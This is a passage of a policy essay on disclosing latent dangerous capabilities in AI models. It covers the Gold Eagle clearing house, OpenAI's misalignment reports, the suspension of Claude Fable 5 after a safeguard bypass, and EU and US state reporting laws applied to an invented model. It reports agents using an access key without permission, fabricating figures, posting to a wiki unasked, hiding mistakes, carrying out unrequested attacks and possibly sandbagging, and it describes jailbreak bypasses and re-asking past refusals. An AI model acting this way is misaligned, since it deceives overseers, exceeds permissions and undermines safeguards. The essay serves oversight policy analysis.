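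Finders also have reasons to keep quiet. Companies worry that the government will leak their trade secrets. A tester who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, employees and contractors had no whistleblower protections for such reports, and nobody had set deadlines for reporting. There was also no procedure for settling disagreements between outside evaluators and developers over how serious a finding was, which mattered a great deal in the Fable 5 case two years later.

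### Gold Eagle and OpenAI's misalignment reports

Congress has not created the office that the 2024 proposal called for. The Bureau of Industry and Security received some test results under an executive order issued by President Biden. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a clearing house, but for software flaws. Under the order, the Treasury must work with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and willing companies to coordinate scans for vulnerabilities, validate the results and distribute patches. The White House (2026) named the clearing house Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. Inside Privacy's *White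 House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* dates the announcement to 14 July.

Gold Eagle adds to VINCE, a platform CISA already used to coordinate work on vulnerabilities. Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) says organisations can use it to report, validate and track "AI-related vulnerabilities" at scale. That phrase could easily mislead someone who has found a new capability in a model, because the order refers only to software vulnerabilities. A report that a model can plan a biological experiment doesn't belong there.

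If one model finds many flaws, however, that is indirect evidence of its skill. If Gold Eagle's forms had fields for the snapshot that found each flaw, the scaffold used and the cost, the clearing house could notice a jump in capability without a separate system. It would still depend on companies volunteering the information. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* similarly says that success depends on industry trusting the system enough to share what it finds. Other channels are appearing too. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, mentions state and private initiatives alongside the federal one.

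Under another part of the order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models have enough cyber skill to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. This process is voluntary, covers only cyber skills and takes place before release, so it has no obvious place for someone who discovers a capability later.

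On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites. The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns* quotes the company saying it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents.

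OpenAI then introduced a framework for "misalignment reports", accounts of models doing things that nobody asked for or wanted. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six incidents published with the framework. In one, a model looking for earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures, and made some up. In another, an agent knew the right answer to a question about lakes but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for later versions of itself on how to hide mistakes.

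These reports mostly cover what models tend to do rather than what they can do, though a single incident can be evidence of both. If an agent publishes a page in order to cite it, that shows it can publish pages, but not how often it would succeed. OpenAI gave a good reason for the new framework, which is that decisions about AI development need evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". But OpenAI still chooses which incidents to report, and Engadget mentions no deadline for reporting them and no outside check on the selection. In the DSEwiki case, outsiders had to find the evidence themselves.

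### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept its ordinary users from Mythos 5's hacking skills. (Fable 5's undisclosed limits on AI development work were a separate dispute.)

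InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. However, AISI had made progress towards one in early testing.

By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a narrower method. They worded requests in ways that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code that exploited one, although its safeguards would normally have blocked this work. Strictly speaking, they had found a gap in a safeguard rather than a latent capability, because Anthropic had already said publicly that the underlying model was very good at such work. But Amazon faced the same choices as anyone who finds a latent capability.

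Amazon told Anthropic first. The finding then reached the government partly by accident, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that Amazon shared its researchers' report with officials that evening, and that at least five other companies called senior officials then or the next morning.

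At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 pm.

Accounts of that day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that an ultimatum came without any earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. Call records would settle this, but neither side has published any.

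#### What each side argued

The government believed that the bypass exposed parts of a model with dangerous cyber skills, and that Anthropic had not taken the bypass seriously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, rather than dismissing it "as isolated". An official said other models were not a similar threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This view has some merit, because Anthropic itself had said that such skills were too dangerous to release to the general public, and if Amazon could find a gap within two days, a foreign intelligence service might find a worse one.

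But the bypass does not explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. The government had other concerns, reportedly including unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may have triggered the directive without being the main reason for it.

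Amazon's spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all leading models, including those of other developers. If so, a directive against one company was a poor match for what he had reported.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak" and argued that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The government had given no details of the national security concern in its letter and had described its evidence only verbally.

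Lawyers questioned the directive too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that one of the rules the directive cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, while the directive covered foreign nationals from every country. A letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) described the directive as a licence requirement and a significant new use of export law. Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order had stated that its section on releasing frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing, although Commerce based the directive on a different law.

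#### Anthropic's retest

The restrictions on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated Amazon's tests on other models during the shutdown. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one exploit demonstration.

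Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no skill unique to Mythos-class models, which is probably right about the tasks in Amazon's report. But a task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to show whether the technique would also unlock harder work. A more useful test would try Fable 5, with the bypass, on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, the safeguards would still be blocking the skills those tasks require. Anthropic reports no such test. It also doesn't give the number of attempts per model, so readers can't tell whether the weaker models succeeded every time or once in fifty tries.

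Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a replication of the retest. The closest thing to independent confirmation comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the paper showed the kind of ordinary defensive work that every capable model can do. She didn't report running the tests herself, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

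More than 100 security specialists signed an open letter against the directive. The letter claimed that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the open-weight Kimi could do the same things, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports the same claim without test results to support it. Many of the signatories use these models every day, so their opinion has some value, but Moussouris wrote that colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's paper.

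Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This secondhand account supports the claim about the safeguards but not the comparison between models.

#### Scoring the bypass

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria and is developing the method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Applied to Amazon's finding, the criteria give roughly this:

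| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass, on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets well beyond what existing tools can do | Low for the tasks in the report, unknown for harder ones |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low, with several flaws but only one exploit |
| Ease of weaponization | The technique needs little skill and few attempts | Medium, because the researchers did some of the work by hand |
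| Discoverability | Others can easily find or obtain the technique | High, since Amazon found it within two days |

The June proposal doesn't explain how to combine the four criteria, and in this case the method determines the result. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, and the bypass gets 0 for capability gain and 1, 2 and 3 for the others. Adding the scores gives 6 out of 12, which sounds moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying seems closer to the truth, because a bypass that adds nothing to what people can already do is harmless however easy it is to find. But it makes the result depend heavily on capability gain, the criterion on which the government and Anthropic disagreed. If officials had given capability gain a 3, the product would have been 18 out of a possible 81.

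The score would still have been useful in June, because it would have focused the argument on a question that a test can answer. Somebody other than the developer should run that test, because the developer benefits from a low score, which spares it a recall. Each score also needs a date, because the situation can change. The technique became more discoverable once people began describing it in public, and its discoverability matters less now that Anthropic has trained a new classifier to block it.

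Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If each try had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. Anthropic adds that the rare answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps user data for 30 days, partly to catch people who keep trying the same thing.

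Anthropic acknowledges that its fix, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block this behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and in a later post complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic had deliberately given the original safeguards a margin, blocking many requests that were probably harmless so that a small gap would expose only harmless work. Widening this margin makes a bypass less dangerous but also makes the model less useful. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass reached no further than the margin.

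#### What a clearing house might have changed

Under the 2024 proposal, Amazon would have sent a written report to Anthropic and the coordinator at the same time. The responsible agency would have checked the report before anyone escalated it. A comparison with Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 could have been ready within days. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention any official repeating the tests before the directive went out, about a day after Jassy's call.

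A coordinator would not have removed the political hostility between Anthropic and the administration, and the coordinator could have reached the same decision. O'Brien and colleagues themselves list new export controls among the possible responses to a dangerous capability. But with a coordinator, Anthropic would have known what evidence it had to answer. Amazon reported in a sensible order. According to Moussouris's description of Amazon's report, the researchers tested three Claude models. Results from other developers' models would have helped officials judge whether the skill was unusual.

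Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, to take part in the new clearing house and to monitor reports around the clock. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. These are reasonable channels for reporting jailbreaks. Researchers who find a new capability without a jailbreak could use them too, but Anthropic doesn't invite such reports in its description.

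### How much time a delay buys

Delaying publication or withdrawing a hosted model helps only until people can get the same capability elsewhere. The lag between hosted and open-weight models gives a rough limit on how long that takes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with the hosted models that performed about equally well on its cyber tests. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on a set of 70 short tasks. On simulated networks, which require long chains of attacks, it was level only with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Its lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

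The lag runs from the hosted model's release, so a capability that takes a while to discover leaves less time:

time left = open-weight lag − time since the hosted model's release

An open model is likely to match a released model's dangerous skill four to seven months after the release. If someone finds the skill three months after release, defenders have one to four months before that happens. If finding it takes five months, they have at most two, and an open model may already have the skill. A 135-day limit on secrecy, like the one Anthropic set in April, lasts about four and a half months, so an open model could match the skill before the limit expires even if the finder reports it on the day of release.

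By this measure, open models would match Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, sometime between early August and early November. AISI warns against that kind of prediction because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had measured, and open models may take longer to match them. But AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The result for simulated networks also rests on only a few examples, and none of this applies to biology or other fields.

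The lag is an estimate for overall cyber skill, and a particular finding may have no lag. If Anthropic's retest is right, Kimi K2.7 could already do everything in Amazon's demonstration, so switching off Fable 5 for 19 days didn't keep that skill from anyone. The suspension did take a strong model away from defenders, and it could have delayed attackers only if the same bypass also unlocked harder tasks, which nobody has publicly tested. A finder considering a long delay should first run the test on the best open models available, because they may already have the capability.

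When open models catch up, they are often much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

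### When nobody can recall the weights

If the capability is first found in an open-weight model, one of the two conditions for useful secrecy has already failed, because anyone may have the model. The other condition, that malicious actors don't know what the model can do, may hold for a while, which is a reason to keep the method private. But the finder can't know how long they will remain unaware, because other people can run the same search on their own machines without leaving a trace.

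In this situation the finder should go to the defenders at once instead of waiting for the developer to respond. If the model is skilled at finding flaws in one type of software, the finder should help that software's maintainers use the same model to find the flaws first. If the skill is biological, the finder may need to warn companies that make DNA to order, so they can screen orders more carefully. O'Brien and colleagues note that cloud companies can refuse to host a model. That would stop some users, but not those with their own hardware.

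The developer still needs to know about the capability, because it may be about to release a stronger version. It can hold back that version's weights, test other models from the same family, and warn the companies that host the current one. It can also publish a fix for the scaffold or a new version of the model with the capability removed, though people who want the capability will keep the old file.

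A short delay with a fixed end date is easier to justify here than a long one. Once maintainers have had time to fix the most serious flaws, continued silence mostly hurts organisations that haven't heard the warning, while anyone who has found the method independently can keep using it. The finder can then publish the result and the defensive measures, and hold back the exact prompts or training data for longer if those would save an attacker a lot of work.

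## What the law requires developers to record, update and report

An outside finder can mostly choose whom to tell and when, but a large developer has less freedom because the European Union and three American states have passed laws on what it must record, update and report. These laws are easiest to compare by applying each to the same case, in which a developer learns that its released model is more dangerous than it had claimed, but nobody has been hurt.

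### An invented case

A developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model called Kestrel with more than 10^26 computing operations. It releases Kestrel as a hosted service in Europe and the United States on 1 February 2027. In the system card, the developer claims that Kestrel "cannot break into a defended company network without human help". It had tested this on simulated networks in 30 runs of 2 million tokens each, and Kestrel had failed every time.

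On 1 June, an engineer repeats the test with a better scaffold and 50 million tokens per run, and Kestrel succeeds in 9 of 30 runs. The weights are the same as in February. As far as anyone at the company knows, no customer has used Kestrel in this way.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two sets of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 requires nearly all of them to produce technical documentation and to provide information to companies that build on their models. Article 55 applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

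Neither article sets a deadline in days. The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under it. Suppose that Kestrel's developer has signed the Code.

#### What the February test should have included

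Appendix 3 of the chapter requires testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by fine-tuning the model and adapting computing budgets, scaffolds and tools. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage and the way people are expected to use the model. They also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score. For most risks, the European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for testing. Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

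By this standard, the February test was probably too weak. AISI had reported in March 2026 that a run with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which almost any criminal group could afford. The developer could argue that nobody had the better scaffold in February, but that wouldn't justify the small budget.

When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, the chapter requires it to include a safety margin in case weak elicitation caused tests to miss something or the model's capabilities later improve. If Kestrel's developer had assumed in February that the model might be much better at hacking than it looked, and had added safeguards to match, the June result might change very little.

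#### What the June result triggers

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would change that judgment. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification.

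One of the chapter's examples is a development suggesting that the original assessment was "materially inaccurate", which describes Kestrel well. Another is a material change in capabilities, including through extra tools or more computing power while the model runs. The duty therefore applies even if the weights are the same.

The developer also has to repeat the risk assessment behind the report. Under Measure 1.2, this means identifying the risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and, if not, adding safeguards and starting again. The developer can reuse any parts of the February assessment that still hold. If the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". Kestrel's developer could restrict the hosted service within days.

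Measure 1.2 also requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer chooses. The trigger points can depend on time, the number of users or the computing power available to the model. If Kestrel's developer had decided to retest whenever customers could buy a much larger token budget, it might have found the capability before June.

The deadlines in the Kestrel case would be:

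| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Repeat the assessment and update the Model Report | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after 1 June |
| Offer the better scaffold to customers | Probably only after completing the assessment and the update |
| Give the AI Office the updated report | Five business days after internal approval, so 7 July if managers approve it on 30 June |
| Send the regular update | 1 August, six months after release, if Kestrel is among the developer's most capable models |

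A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay.

The five-day deadline starts only when the developer's own managers approve the update, so a slow internal review would postpone it. The six-month update limits the delay, but a developer can skip that update if the model's capabilities "have not changed" since the last report. The argument that a latent capability was there all along, and so has not changed, seems weak because the June result triggers an update under a separate rule anyway, and signatories are supposed to interpret the European Commission's chapter in light of its purpose.

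#### Who sees the new report

The AI Office gets the full report, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The report must include all relevant test results, how the testers elicited and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An update also needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. A developer that keeps good evaluation records would already have most of this information.

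The public may see much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their reports and updates only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's chapter sets no deadline for publishing the summary or correcting a system card. The AI Office could therefore know about Kestrel's hacking skill, at least for a while, when the public system card still described the model as lacking it.

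Companies that build products on Kestrel might not hear about the capability either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories have to keep their Article 53 documentation current and normally provide it to these companies within 14 days. But the standard form covers matters such as licensing, training data and energy use, and has no category for dangerous capabilities.

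#### Incidents and records

If Kestrel had already caused harm, the developer would have much less time. It would have to send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain violations of fundamental rights. The same limits apply if the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. After the first report, the European Commission's chapter requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

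A successful test on a simulated network is not a serious incident, so none of these limits applies to the Kestrel case. The test probably isn't a "near miss" either, which the chapter defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A clearer example would be a customer attacking a hospital and the hospital blocking the attack. A near miss doesn't need its own report, but it may be another reason to update the Model Report.

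The developer must record the June result whatever it decides to do about it. Signatories have to keep a detailed, current description of their evaluations and results for at least 10 years after release, which for Kestrel means until at least February 2037. They also have to keep track of key decisions about risk. They must keep incident records for at least five years.

The chapter also covers capabilities that outsiders find. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Nor may they delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. The European Commission's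 limit of about six weeks is shorter than the 135 days that Anthropic allowed itself for its sealed vulnerability reports.

#### Developers that have not signed, and enforcement

Developers must comply with the Act even if they choose not to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute explains that they can show compliance by other appropriate means. If Kestrel's developer had not signed, Article 55 would still require it to assess and reduce the risk. The five-day and six-month deadlines would not bind it, but it would have to convince the Commission that its own approach was adequate.

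The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This extension covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Kestrel.

As adopted in 2024, Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Kestrel's developer, the maximum would be about $60 million. Because the powers are so new, there is little precedent for how the Commission will interpret "a reasonable amount of time". A developer could probably defend taking two weeks more easily than waiting for the August update.

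### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, and only they face civil penalties. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

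#### No duty to update the system card

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute to it. Since Kestrel succeeded only with a better scaffold and more tokens, its developer might claim this exception. Running an older model in the same scaffold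 with the same token limit would show whether Kestrel itself made a material difference.

AGORA's text does not require a developer to revise a transparency report when it later learns that the report was wrong. Kestrel's developer must publish a new report only if it releases a substantially modified version of the model. The developer largely decides what counts as substantial, because the law lets it set out in its own safety framework how it makes that judgment.

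#### What counts as an incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. AGORA's text lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
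- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three require harm, so they don't cover the Kestrel case. They probably don't cover OpenAI's agent accessing the Australian Medicare portal either, since nobody has reported injury or damage on that scale.

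The fourth kind could cover Kestrel if the model failed the February tests on purpose. The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but the February tests were about hacking. A developer could argue that a capability test is neither a control nor monitoring, and the law does not settle this. The developer may therefore have 15 days to report it if the model was sandbagging, but has nothing to report if the tests missed the capability because the budget was too small.

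In its findings, the legislature explained that timely reports let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But the reporting duty covers only incidents, so the state may first hear of a new capability after somebody has used it to cause harm.

#### False statements

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The sentence in Kestrel's system card falls under this rule, assuming an attack by Kestrel could cause damage on the scale the law requires.

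The developer's best defence would be a dated record of the February tests. However, zero successes in 30 runs is compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5%, even with the same scaffold and budget, so the tests did not justify "cannot". The developer would have been much safer writing "Kestrel did not succeed in 30 runs with 2 million tokens each", which would still have been true in June, though incomplete by then.

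From 1 June, the developer can't repeat the old claim in good faith. It is less clear whether leaving the February card online counts as making the statement again, and AGORA's text doesn't address this. Adding a dated correction to the card would take an afternoon and remove most of the doubt.

#### Other ways the state might find out

Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Kestrel's developer promises in its framework to retest models every six months, or to correct system cards after new findings, the state can penalise it for breaking that promise. Developers don't have these duties unless they promise them, which gives them a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can change its framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

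AGORA's text also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are confidential and, by default, due every three months. If Kestrel's developer uses the model internally and takes the June result into account in such an assessment, the state could learn of the result by September.

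The engineer is free to report more than the company is required to. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has been hurt. O'Brien and colleagues had found no such protection in 2024. The law still doesn't protect outside evaluators, because it defines a covered person as an employee.

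A developer that redacts a document it has to publish must keep the redacted information for five years. The law has no general requirement to keep test transcripts, prompts or results. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the annual revenue of Kestrel's developer.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a month before Kestrel's release. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December, after negotiating a replacement that she signed on 27 March 2026. The replacement changed most of the duties in the 2025 version.

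The original, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. They would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. This duty did not survive. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended text, repeals the original article and puts a new one in its place that closely follows California's law. The main changes are:

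| Subject | Original | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Detailed enough to replicate, kept for five years after use ends | No such duty, though redacted information must be kept for five years |
| Testing procedure | Must consider modification, more computing power and combination with other software | Developer describes its own thresholds and how it assesses them |
| Unreasonably risky models | Developer may not deploy them | No such ban |
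| Reportable events without harm | Several, if they show an increased risk | Deception of the developer |
| False statements | Also covers knowing omissions | No mention of omissions, and an exception for good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The original version would have handled the Kestrel case much better. It required the developer's testing procedure to cover whether more computing power or other software would make the model more dangerous, and the engineer changed both in June. It also required records detailed enough to replicate the tests, so an investigator could have repeated the February test. After June, the ban on unreasonably risky deployment would have forced the developer to decide whether it could keep offering Kestrel without new safeguards.

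The original also defined a reportable "safety incident" more broadly. For example, it included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model carried out unrequested attacks, might have met that definition but don't obviously meet the amended one. Kestrel's June result probably meets neither definition, because Kestrel did what the engineer asked.

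The case for the amendment is reasonable. A developer operating in both states can now follow nearly the same rules in each and doesn't have to guess what a regulator would consider an unreasonable risk. But California's law has no replication duty either, so matching it left both states without one.

Under the amended act, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. As in California, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the limit to 24 hours.

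Suppose the engineer also finds evidence on 1 June that Kestrel failed the February tests on purpose, and that this counts as an incident. The report would be due in New York by 4 June and in California by 16 June. If managers took until 10 June to agree that an incident had occurred, they could have missed the New York deadline, because the evidence alone might have been enough for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The developer's timeline should therefore give both the date the evidence was found and the date managers agreed that it showed an incident.

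If a model only needed more tokens to show a capability, New York does not require the developer to report it. The state's rules on transparency reports, false statements and internal-use summaries are much like California's. The New York State Senate's text has no section protecting whistleblowers, though other laws may protect them.

The new office can adopt further rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could require developers to give notice when they discover that a published risk assessment was wrong. Developers should check for such rules as well as the act.

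### Illinois

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the signing date as 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. Both law firms describe the act as largely modelled on the California and New York laws.

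Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit and safety-framework duties begin a year later. Kestrel's developer would therefore not have to be audited under the act until at least seven months after the engineer's discovery.

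*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026) describes the audits as checks on whether developers comply with the act, and gives a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Because a compliance audit does not retest the model, an auditor could confirm that the developer fully followed its framework without noticing that 2 million tokens was too small a budget. But an auditor who asked for all the evaluation results since release would find the June runs, and could ask why the system card had not changed. The usefulness of the audits for latent capabilities will therefore depend on which documents auditors can demand.

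Like the other two states, Illinois requires a transparency report before a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Because the act closely follows the other states' laws, it probably also doesn't require developers to report a capability that hasn't led to an incident.

### Triggers, deadlines, records and penalties

The second column of this table applies to the Kestrel case as it stands, with no harm and no deception by the model.

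| Regime | Duty triggered by the capability alone | First report of an incident | Retention | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signatory of the Code | New assessment and updated Model Report in a "reasonable" time, to the AI Office five business days after approval | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 10 years after release for evaluations, 5 years for incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
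| EU, not a signatory | Assess and reduce the risk, by means the Commission accepts as adequate | Without undue delay | Depends on the developer's own method of compliance | Same |
| California | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 5 years, for redacted information only | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | None | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 5 years, for redacted information only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
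| Illinois, from 2027 | Probably none, but audits from 2028 may reveal it | 72 hours | Check the final text | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

In California and New York, a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a released model doesn't have to tell the state or the public if no incident has occurred. It must not lie about the capability, and it must keep any relevant promises in its framework. The federal reporting channels are voluntary. In the EU, the developer must act and a signatory must tell the AI Office, but nobody has to tell the public by any particular date. Most of these duties don't apply below the thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the two states, even if a small model has the same capability as Kestrel.

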